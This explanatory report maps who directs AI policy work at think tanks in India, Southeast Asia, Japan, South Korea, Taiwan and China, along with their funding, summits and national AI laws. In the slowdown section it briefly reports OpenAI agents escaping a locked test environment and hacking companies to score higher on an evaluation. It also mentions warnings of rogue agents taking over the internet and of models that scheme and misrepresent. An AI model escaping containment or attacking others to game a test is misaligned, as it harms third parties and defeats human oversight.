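# Who directs AI and technology policy work at Asian think tanks

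## What counts as a think tank, and who directs its AI work

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy and tries to influence it. Many think tanks in India, Southeast Asia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China now have people working on artificial intelligence. They write papers on how governments should regulate it, advise the committees that draft the rules, and meet foreign counterparts to discuss its dangers. Much of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the governments they advise publish voluntary guidelines, which carry no penalty of their own. Some have passed laws meant to promote the industry, and China enforces binding rules.

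Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán (2025) acknowledge in *State of the Sector Report 2025* that think tanks are hard to define, and describe them broadly as organisations that do research and use evidence to inform or influence policy. In the worldwide directory behind their report, 67% of the entries are non-profits, 16% university institutes, 8% governmental bodies and 5% businesses. These shares are a poor guide to AI policy in Asia, since only about a fifth of the entries are in South, East or Southeast Asia and the directory is not presented as complete. But the broad description suits the region, because one limited to independent non-profits would leave out most of the people in China whose advice on AI reaches the government.

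### Who pays, and who appoints the head

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi is a private institute governed by a board of trustees and funded by both companies and ministries. In a quarterly list of contributions from around the start of 2023, ORF recorded 25 million rupees from the conglomerate Reliance Industries as core funding and a general grant, and about 18 million from India's Ministry of External Affairs for projects. Core funding pays for salaries and rent, so losing a core donor harms an institute more than losing a project. ORF also lists the chief executive of Reliance Foundation as a trustee and honorary treasurer. These ties don't prove interference. The head of such an institute can criticise a bill or a ministry in public, which a civil servant cannot, but would probably hesitate to campaign against the largest donor's business interests.

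Carnegie India, also in New Delhi, is a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, which announces the branch's directors. The Endowment prints a notice under its articles that it "does not take institutional positions". Directors and fellows at Carnegie India therefore speak as individuals, and the branch has no position of its own on AI regulation. It does need the goodwill of its host country, though, which gives its staff a reason to be tactful.

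At a university centre, the university appoints the head and usually pays the basic costs. Academic freedom protects what the head says to the extent that the country upholds it. A centre can also have several leaders. Xie (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, names Yang Bin as chair of the management committee of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. Yang is also vice-chair of the university's council, and such a committee chair does not necessarily set the research agenda.

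A state institute gets its budget and its head from the government. The head can explain policy and argue over details before a decision, but is badly placed to oppose the decision afterwards. In return, the institute gets steadier funding. At a session on On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report*, participants heard that more than half of the organisations surveyed depend mostly or entirely on project grants, and that some government-backed think tanks in Southeast Asia are exceptions. The line between state and private is not always clear. In Cambodia, according to KAS's *Special report on the evolving role of think tanks in Cambodia*, even autonomous organisations and foreign foundations register with state ministries, "balancing autonomy with alignment".

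Consultancies sell or give advice under their own name, and their founders usually run them. Concordia AI, an advisory body in Beijing, is the main example in AI safety. The archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists regular briefs on Chinese policy, an annual report and a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 the organisation reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, had stagnated. A consultancy's head can make such a pointed statement because it is a measurement, but openly criticising the officials and companies the consultancy needs access to would be riskier.

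The last kind is the research laboratory that also advises government. It mainly produces science, so it only partly fits the definition, but in China its director may have more influence than the head of any policy institute. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes how the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab began to publish policy papers alongside its technical work. In one, the lab asked governments to treat the results of safety research as public goods. Sheehan explains that such people matter because academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while business leaders there are less able and less inclined to shape public debate than their American peers.

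Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, shows how much a person's public statements about AI can depend on the setting. In a 2021 paper, quoted by Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors wrote that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" if an AI system began to improve itself without sufficient countermeasures in place. In December 2026, he said on a panel in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post). The two views are compatible, but a reader who knows only one of these statements will misunderstand his position.

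The limits on speech are tightest in China. Chinese experts can talk about human extinction, but they cannot easily depart from the state's position once it has taken one in public. Xue Lan, who holds several posts and whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls an important external adviser to China's cabinet, put his name to a 2023 paper that warned of extinction. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) contrast the harsh official reaction to American calls for a slowdown with their own conversations, in which some influential members of China's AI policy community showed interest in the idea. Those conversations are anonymous, but they are a good reason not to treat a public refusal as a Chinese expert's whole opinion.

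In East and Southeast Asia, the share of think tanks that said political polarisation significantly affected them rose from 7% to 35% in a year, according to On Think Tanks' *Launching the State of the Sector 2025*. The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain because the survey is voluntary and different think tanks may have answered each time.

### Three roles, and how to date a post

An institution head is the president, director or dean responsible for the whole organisation, and often has little to do with AI. A programme head runs the AI or technology team and sets its research agenda. The expert whom journalists quote most may be neither of these, but a fellow who writes clearly and returns their calls.

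At Carnegie India, the title of director can mislead readers about who does the AI work. The director, Anit Mukherjee, came from university positions and an earlier fellowship at a defence institute (Carnegie India, *Anit Mukherjee*). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), the centre's collection on India's AI summit, had six authors, all fellows or analysts in the centre's Technology and Society programme. They are a better starting point than the director for learning what Carnegie India's people think about AI.

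News coverage can also make it unclear who directs a think tank's work. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports on the Hong Kong panel where Gao spoke, but the "leaders" in its headline were AI experts, not China's political leadership. When the state-run Global Times writes that "Chinese experts said" something, as in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), its editors have chosen which experts to ask. Frequent quotation is evidence that a person is available and acceptable to the outlet, but only weak evidence that the person directs anything.

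Dating a tenure requires distinguishing three dates: the day the organization announces the appointment, the day the person starts, and the last day on which one of the organization's own pages still lists the person in the post. For example, Igoe (2016), in *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership*, interviewed Raja Mohan in January 2016 as the newly named first director of Carnegie India, whose office was not due to open until April. Counting his tenure from the announcement would include three months before the office opened.

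Organisations often don't publish start dates, so this report gives two months, one for when a director was named and one for when the organisation's website listed them in post. The Carnegie Endowment, Carnegie India's parent body, named Mukherjee "the next director" on 3 February in *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026), and the centre's own page showed the title in August, so the entry reads "named February 2026, in post August 2026". A staff page is imperfect evidence that someone is still in post, because organisations are slow to take down the pages of people who have left.

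### Three questions for every leader

People who direct AI policy work in Delhi, Seoul and Beijing seldom respond to one another, so comparing their views requires putting the same questions to all of them: which AI risks should take priority, whether rules should be binding, and whether developers should slow frontier AI.

Almost everyone will agree that almost every AI risk is a concern, so how people rank the risks matters more than which ones they list. Some start with loss of control or with misuse, such as help in making biological weapons, while others start with harms that exist today. Sheehan notes that part of the policy world sees talk of catastrophe as a distraction from biased sentencing algorithms and AI-driven targeting in war. In poorer countries, the worry that they will miss out on the technology can outrank all of these.

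Positions on AI rules range from voluntary guidelines to detailed binding regulation. A framework law falls between the two: it sets aims, establishes bodies and imposes general duties, but leaves the detail to later rules. A leader may want such a law and still oppose fines, so readers learn little from "supports AI legislation" unless they also know what happens to a company that ignores the statute.

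Chinese answers about risk can be ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, explains that AI safety is about human control over the systems, while AI security covers matters such as hacking and the content that models produce. Policy documents and industry papers often leave it unclear which is meant. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear.

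In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* (safety or security) of artificial intelligence, in a passage that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Sheehan infers from these other topics that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, and notes that AI-generated content came up in a different section. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, warns against applying that reading to other documents. It examined standards from China's internet regulator that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity". Each reading seems right for the text it describes. So when a Chinese leader puts *anquan* first, a foreign reader can't tell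 from the word alone which risk the leader is prioritising.

### The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

These leaders repeatedly write about two sets of events, the older of which is a series of international meetings. The British government held the first, on the risks of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. States and companies agreed there that governments should test new models before release, and several countries then set up state-backed AI safety institutes to do this testing. In Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to link the institutes in a network, and sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

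The Paris summit in February 2025 shifted its focus to sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. The American vice president complained of excessive European regulation, while Britain found the text too weak on national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The theme of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was "impact", meaning the spread of useful AI to people who do not yet have it.

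Singh and colleagues counted how often "AI safety" occurs in each declaration:

| Summit | References to "AI safety" | Who endorsed the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU, with China and India |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | A small group of mostly rich countries and the EU, without China or India |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or Britain |
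| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with the US, China and Russia |

A word count is a crude measure, since safety remained on the agenda in Delhi under the name "secure and trusted AI", and a working group there proposed a shared library of safety tests for poorer countries. Singh and colleagues see the long list of signatories as a success for India, as one might expect from researchers in New Delhi. They have a point, because no earlier summit had persuaded the United States, China and Russia to sign the same text. But the text relied on voluntary measures, which made it easier to sign. Asian experts still disagree about whether the change was a broadening or a retreat, and the question will come up again at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

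### The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

The other event began with an accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

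A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

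Their employers went further on 12 September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of new models and warning that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis added that "the details need working through".

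Amodei's passages on China matter more in Asia than the rest of his essay. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, and proposed protecting that lead with tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. This answered the standard American objection that a pause lets China catch up, but in Beijing it looked like containment. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering" and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang observe that this official anger was mostly about how Amodei had written about China, and that pacing received little attention. The July letter, which did not include the passages on China, had drawn no official statement.

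A leader asked about slowing frontier AI may therefore be responding to any of several proposals: building the means to slow down, slowing down now, or slowing down now while holding China back. A Chinese expert who rejects the last may not object to the first. The difficulty is different in India, which is not yet pushing the frontier. Analysts there told CNA, in *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), that the more immediate concern is wider adoption and managing its consequences.

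## India and Southeast Asia: adoption first, with voluntary rules

Many AI policy experts in India and Southeast Asia think their countries should first spread the use of AI and write binding rules later, if at all. Governments there have mostly agreed, although Vietnam now has a binding AI law and India is preparing one.

The table lists people who lead this work or do much of it. Entries without a month in the last column give posts as they stood in 2025. A dash marks an unknown start date. Indonesia and Thailand have no entry.

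| Body | Person | Post | Start | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie India, New Delhi | Anit Mukherjee | Director | Named February 2026, due to start July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Takshashila Institution, Bengaluru | Nitin Pai | Co-founder and director | — | June 2026 |
| Takshashila Institution | Pranay Kotasthane | Deputy director, chair of the High-Tech Geopolitics programme | — | November 2026 |
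| Takshashila Institution | Bharath Reddy | Associate fellow, High-Tech Geopolitics programme | — | November 2026 |
| Observer Research Foundation (ORF), New Delhi | Samir Saran | President | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| ORF | Sameer Patil | Director, Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| National University of Singapore (NUS) | Simon Chesterman | Law professor, also senior director of AI governance at the national programme AI Singapore | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
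| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | Lam Kwok Yan | Executive director | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), Singapore | Benjamin Ang | Head, Centre of Excellence for National Security | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Institute of Strategic and International Studies, Malaysia | Farlina Said | Director, cyber and technology policy | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
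| Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, Vietnam | Nguyen Quang Dong | Director | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |

### Who does the AI work in India

Mukherjee, a former army officer and a scholar of civil-military relations, succeeded Rudra Chaudhuri, who had led Carnegie India since 2018. The Carnegie Endowment gave Arun K. Singh, a former ambassador to Washington, a leadership role in the months between. The branch has also lost Amlan Mohanty, a former fellow and one of its main writers on AI rules, who joined the AI company Anthropic in April 2026.

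Carnegie India describes the subjects of its Technology and Society programme but does not name a programme head. Konark Bhandari, a fellow, has the most senior title among the contributors to the programme's collection on the Delhi summit. Nidhi Singh, an associate fellow, wrote the collection's review of the summits and hosts episodes of Carnegie India's podcast.

At Takshashila, a think tank and policy school, the institution head, Pai, and the programme head, Kotasthane, both publish on AI. Reddy does most of the writing, however, and had written or co-written seven of the eight recent publications listed on the institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page in November 2026. On that page, Takshashila commits itself to competitive markets and open technologies. It is also open about putting India's interests first. *A Pathway to AI Governance* (Reddy, Pai and colleagues, 2023) examined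 each stage of the AI supply chain to find the rules that would serve India best.

The prime minister chairs NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank. B.V.R. Subrahmanyam was its chief executive in 2025, but his term was due to end in February 2026, so he may no longer hold the post. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) presents AI as a way to raise economic growth to 8% a year. The title refers to the goal of a developed India by 2047.

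NITI Aayog once led the government's thinking on AI rules. It published a national strategy in 2018 and two papers on responsible AI in 2021, which set out seven principles. The IT ministry has since taken over. In November 2025 it issued India's AI Governance Guidelines, which have seven principles of their own. NITI Aayog was only one participant in the drafting committee. Its older documents never had legal force, so the government did not need to repeal them, and lawyers still use them. Mondaq's *India's Multilayered, Decentralised and Principle-Driven AI Governance Framework*, for example, takes a working definition of AI from the 2018 strategy.

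The same names recur across these bodies. According to EnterpriseAM, the drafting committee also included the law firm Trilegal, Microsoft Research India and a software industry think tank. Rahul Matthan, a Trilegal partner, sat on the expert council for NITI Aayog's growth report, alongside the chairman of Tata Sons and two McKinsey partners. The Takshashila Institution's *Team Takshashila* page lists him as visiting faculty. Indian institutions that agree about AI may not have reached the same view independently.

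### The argument for adoption first

While still at Carnegie India, Chaudhuri argued for adopting AI first and regulating it as the technology develops. *India's AI Advantage*, an account of Chaudhuri's views, emphasizes using AI now to help citizens, rather than theoretical fears of superintelligence. The main example is crop advice, which 16 million farmers already receive from AI systems in several languages.

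The argument has three premises. India does not build frontier models, so it has little control over how developers train them. The harms to Indians come from how people use AI. Binding rules introduced too early would slow the spread of useful tools. A government that accepts all three will rely on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, and add a binding rule only when a particular harm requires one.

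The November 2025 guidelines follow this reasoning, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The government calls its approach "techno-legal", meaning that technical tools should handle some of what other countries cover by law. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, complained that many countries "treat it as a legal challenge, believing a law will ensure safety", as quoted in Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. India's AI safety institute is accordingly a virtual network of institutions that does research and develops tests. This light structure suits the divided expert opinion described in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment post, which said some experts hoped such an institute would connect rich and poor countries, while others feared one more bureaucracy, set up because the West wanted it.

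India does not yet build frontier models, but the government is trying to change that. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the government has selected proposals for twenty Indian models, twelve of them large language models, and approved 9.3 million hours of computing time on AI chips for 237 projects. The Indian company Sarvam AI signed the voluntary commitments for frontier developers at the Delhi summit alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Debjani Ghosh, who led NITI Aayog's frontier technology hub in 2025, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that India needed both frontier research and wider adoption, so choosing between them was the wrong debate.

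A country can also influence models it does not build. ORF Middle East, an affiliate of the Delhi institute, points out that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users of frontier systems are in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. It calls this leverage substantial but largely unrealised. Companies that want those users would have reason to accept some conditions, especially if several countries asked for the same ones.

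**The harms come from use.** Deepfakes are the best evidence for this premise, and they led to India's first binding duties specific to AI. Since 20 February 2026, online platforms have had to take down AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes that these duties apply only to intermediaries, such as social media platforms, and are not a general AI law. Takshashila's Arindam Goswami states the wider principle in the title of an August 2026 article, "Govern AI where it can actually hurt you".

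India's digital rights groups also worry about how AI is used, but draw a different conclusion. The Internet Freedom Foundation in New Delhi has tracked facial recognition projects by Indian police and other public bodies since 2020. It objects that the data protection law, which the government relies on to govern AI, lets the government exempt its own agencies. Voluntary guidelines from the state are a weak safeguard if the state is among the most powerful users of AI. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, which Jhalak Kakkar led in 2025, approaches technology policy through constitutional rights. IT for Change in Bengaluru focuses on the few companies further up the supply chain that control data and computing power. Dependence on those companies grows with adoption even when nobody misuses AI, so this concern does not fit the premise.

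The break-ins by OpenAI's agents raise a different objection. They happened during testing, before any customer had used the agents, so a country that regulates only use has no rule for such a case. Its companies can be victims as easily as American ones.

The premise that **early rules slow adoption** has the least evidence behind it. A licence requirement would certainly burden an Indian start-up more than Google, and a statute from 2023 might already look dated. But the obstacles Indian experts describe are often not legal. Goswami, in Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), recommends a shared layer of public digital infrastructure to lower institutional barriers to adoption. Nadkarni cites an industry study that rated nearly 70% of India's early-career technology workers as proficient with AI, but only about 23% as "AI-native", meaning closer to being able to build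 and supervise AI systems.

Carnegie India's own researchers depart from the premise on data centres. Singh and colleagues want the government to set water and energy conditions now, because adding them after construction would be harder. The same reasoning could apply to AI systems in hospitals or courts. Singh and colleagues also note that the Delhi declaration treats public trust as a condition for the benefits of AI, and people may trust a system more if somebody is liable for its mistakes.

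### India's move towards a law

The government has moved away from the adoption-first position. In December 2025 S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, wanted no new AI law unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). A member of parliament had introduced an AI ethics and accountability bill that month, but private members' bills rarely pass.

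In April 2026 the ministry set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a committee of ministries under Vaishnaw. Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group was to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models. Vaishnaw called for a new law in June. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes Krishnan agreeing in early July that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Within a week he said the ministry would begin drafting the law.

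On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists safety, deepfakes and harm to users among the paper's subjects, which suggested a law mainly about how AI is used. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The report linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Foreign models have therefore already affected the timing of India's law, and they may also affect its contents. The ministry has not decided whether the law will place duties on frontier developers or what penalties it will carry. It could be a framework law with few sanctions, which many supporters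 of adoption first could accept.

### Indian views on a slowdown

At Takshashila, Reddy responded to the September calls to slow frontier AI with an article in The Indian Express on 25 September, "US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems". Five days later, Reddy and Rijesh Panicker, a fellow in the same programme, published the paper "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion". Together, the titles suggest that India gains little by waiting if the leading powers will not slow down. But the forecast does not show that Reddy opposes a slowdown, because a person can think one unlikely and still want it.

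Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of Carnegie India's parent body, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast with Nidhi Singh that people do not take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough. He pointed to early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent, but he does not think the technology should slow down.

Some Indians do want a pause. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, urged India to argue for a temporary, verifiable pause. Frontier companies would admit independent evaluators, and governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more testing or a halt. MK insisted that American and Chinese companies must not use the pause to preserve their lead. This is a newspaper column, not the position of a think tank, but it answers the claim that countries without frontier models have no stake in the matter, since they will have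 to absorb the disruption without having had any say in it.

### Southeast Asia: a regional guide and two hard cases

The ten governments then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary, is meant for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and draws heavily on an earlier framework from Singapore. Organisations that follow it assign internal responsibility for their AI systems, decide how closely people should supervise each decision, manage the systems throughout their working life and tell users about them. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025. Because the guide leaves each country free to legislate, governments with very different legal systems and incomes could agree on it.

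Singapore fits the adoption-first argument poorly because it works on frontier safety despite having no frontier developer of its own. In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University under Lam, the country's AI safety institute. In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from eleven countries, who produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the work into assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them after deployment. Its planning committee included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, the adviser to China's cabinet.

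The consensus is a research agenda. It is not binding and does not recommend that developers slow down, so it is compatible with Singapore's preference for voluntary guidelines. But it undermines the idea that countries should leave the risk of losing control of AI to the countries that build the models. Singapore gives American and Chinese scientists a place to meet, which a small state can do more easily than either of their governments. India, which has many more engineers, could make a similar contribution without giving up its focus on adoption.

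In *We, the Robots?*, a 2021 book on AI and the limits of law, Chesterman proposed an international AI agency modeled partly on the body that inspects nuclear facilities. He later described a "tragedy" of AI governance, in which the states and companies with the most power to regulate the technology have the least interest in doing so, and those that most want regulation have little power to impose it. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, published by Singapore's Asia Research Institute, argues that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no lead in AI, must work closely with the Silicon Valley companies whose technology they depend on, even though they want more independence.

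Vietnam is a test of the claim that binding rules should wait. Its National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2025, the first in Southeast Asia, and it took effect in March 2026. Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026) describes the law as risk-based, with different obligations at different stages of an AI system's life. Vietnam's government wants rapid adoption as much as its neighbours do, and evidently thought it could have that and binding rules too. It will take time to find out whether it was right, because the law gives systems already in use extra time to comply. If Vietnamese companies adopt AI about as fast as those in Malaysia or Indonesia over the next few years, the case for waiting will be much weaker. If they fall behind, researchers will still have to separate the effect of the law from differences in income, skills and computing power.

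## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: national laws meant to promote AI

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have national AI laws, as Vietnam does. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, and Japan and Taiwan followed in 2025. The three laws are mainly meant to help domestic AI industries grow. Companies face few penalties under them so far, but in November 2026 Japan's government outlined a bill that would add some.

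As before, posts not confirmed for 2026 are given as they stood in 2025.

| Body | Person | Post | Start | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on AI strategy, Japan's Cabinet Office | Yutaka Matsuo | Chair, also professor at the University of Tokyo | September 2025 | June 2026 |
| Cabinet Office working group on AI rules, Japan | George Shishido | Chair, also professor at the University of Tokyo | October 2026 | November 2026 |
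| Tokyo College, University of Tokyo | Arisa Ema | Associate professor | — | August 2026 |
| Kyoto University | Hiroki Habuka | Research professor, also chief executive of the consultancy Smart Governance | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | Akiko Murakami | Executive director | February 2024 | April 2026 |
| AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), Japan | Koichi Takahashi | Representative director | — | August 2026 |
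| Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, Japan | Hiroshi Yamakawa | Chair | 2015 | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) | Lee Sang-kyu | President | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), South Korea | Kim Hyung-chul | Director | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), South Korea | Yoon Ji-woong | President | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
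| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | Kim Myung-joo | Director | November 2024 | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| AI Policy Initiative, Seoul National University | Yong Lim | Director | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Government of Taiwan | Audrey Tang | Ambassador-at-large for cyber affairs, also a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), Taiwan | Jeremy Chang | Chief executive | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
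| DSET | Kai-Shen Huang | Head of the democratic governance programme | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Institute for National Defense and Security Research, Taiwan | Tzeng Yi-suo | Head of the cyber security and simulation division | — | Not confirmed for 2026 |

### How the three framework laws work

All three are framework laws, so their practical effect depends largely on the plans, guidelines and decrees that follow them. They differ in what they require of companies, what penalties they set and who writes those later rules.

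| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act | AI Basic Act |
| Fully in force | September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 |
| What companies must do | Cooperate with government measures | Label some AI products, and manage the risks of high-impact and very large systems | Nothing directly |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 30 million won, deferred until at least January 2027 | None |
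| Who writes the details | The government, through a basic plan and guidelines | The science ministry, through decrees and guidelines | The regulator of each sector, using the digital ministry's risk framework |

Japan's law imposes duties mostly on the state. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), companies that use AI in their business "must cooperate" with government measures, but the law sets no punishment for refusing. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations. That could worry a firm with a reputation to protect in Japan but would probably matter less to one with few customers there.

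Japan deliberately left penalties out of the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* attributes this to low investment in AI and slow adoption, which the government hoped to reverse by making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country".

South Korea's law imposes more duties on companies. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of rules, covering transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance duties. High-impact AI systems, which are used where mistakes can do serious damage, such as in healthcare and nuclear safety, must have human oversight. The frontier rules apply to models trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations), according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that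 a system can fall under both the frontier and the high-impact rules. The law also covers foreign companies, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in Korea.

The European Union's AI Act placed duties on the largest general-purpose models before South Korea did, and its computing-power threshold is a tenth of South Korea's. That makes it hard to accept officials' claim, reported by Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, that South Korea's duties on frontier AI are a world first.

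Taiwan's law has only twenty clauses and "does not impose any obligations on the private sector", according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*. Companies may still face obligations without a new AI law. Tseng and Cheng explain in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force* that high-risk products will have to carry clear warnings once the authorities define "high-risk", and that the government must also settle who is liable for them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs has issued version 1.0 of its risk classification framework, which Morrison Foerster describes as a tool for each sector's regulators. The government has two years from January 2026 to amend any laws that conflict with the Act or leave gaps, according to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*. A bank or hospital in Taiwan will therefore learn its duties from its usual regulator, possibly as late as 2028.

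### Japan's advisers

Matsuo, an engineer known for work on deep learning, has chaired the Cabinet Office's expert panel since its first meeting on 19 September 2025. The prime minister appoints the panel's members, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. Japan's education and science ministry also lists Matsuo in a government working group on AI and semiconductors, along with executives from the chipmaker Rapidus, Fujitsu and the AI company Sakana AI (MEXT, 2026).

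Matsuo's own ranking of the risks is harder to find, since a chair mostly sums up what others have said. At an April meeting, he asked for a systematic mix of laws, guidelines, certification and subsidies, according to the minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026). In June he announced a new working group on AI rules, citing the growing risks around AI and cybersecurity.

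Ema studies how technology and society affect each other, and on the panel she most often raises human rights. At the April meeting she proposed that the government's investment targets should reward companies that develop AI responsibly. She also said that companies hesitate to adopt AI partly because it raises ethical and cultural questions that have no single answer, and she wanted philosophers and anthropologists to work on these with engineers. Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (2026) records that she objected in June that the draft national AI plan included little about accountability. She thought the accompanying strategy for individual sectors focused too much on the economy, and gave care work as an example of a sector where fairness matters as well as productivity.

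Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, made the related point at the June meeting that unclear liability is holding Japanese companies back from using AI agents. If he and Ema are right, some rules would speed up adoption, contrary to the common argument in India that early rules slow it down. Neither offered measurements, but Fukuoka advises companies, so he is well placed to know what worries them.

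Habuka, a former official at the economy ministry, is the best-known advocate of agile governance. Artefact's *Prof. Hiroki Habuka* defines this as a distributed model that combines regulation, corporate governance and the management of risks in technical systems. Under this model, the law sets a goal, such as a tolerable rate of accidents, and lets companies decide how to reach it. Companies publish what they did and how well it worked. Regulators, companies and affected groups then examine the results and revise the method, or the goal itself if it proves wrong. A detailed statute would fix the method in advance, and a parliament might need years to correct it.

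Agile governance suits a technology that changes every few months, and Japan's Act requires the government to review it as circumstances change. But agile governance depends on good information, much of which only the companies have. People who are harmed also need some remedy before the next revision.

### Japan's move towards penalties

In Japan, companies answer the government's questions voluntarily under Article 16, and some refused to cooperate, according to the working group's outline of 18 November. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, had warned the expert panel in April about relying on voluntary information. He is now one of the working group's seven members, who also include a representative of the business federation Keidanren and the head of the AI company ABEJA (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026).

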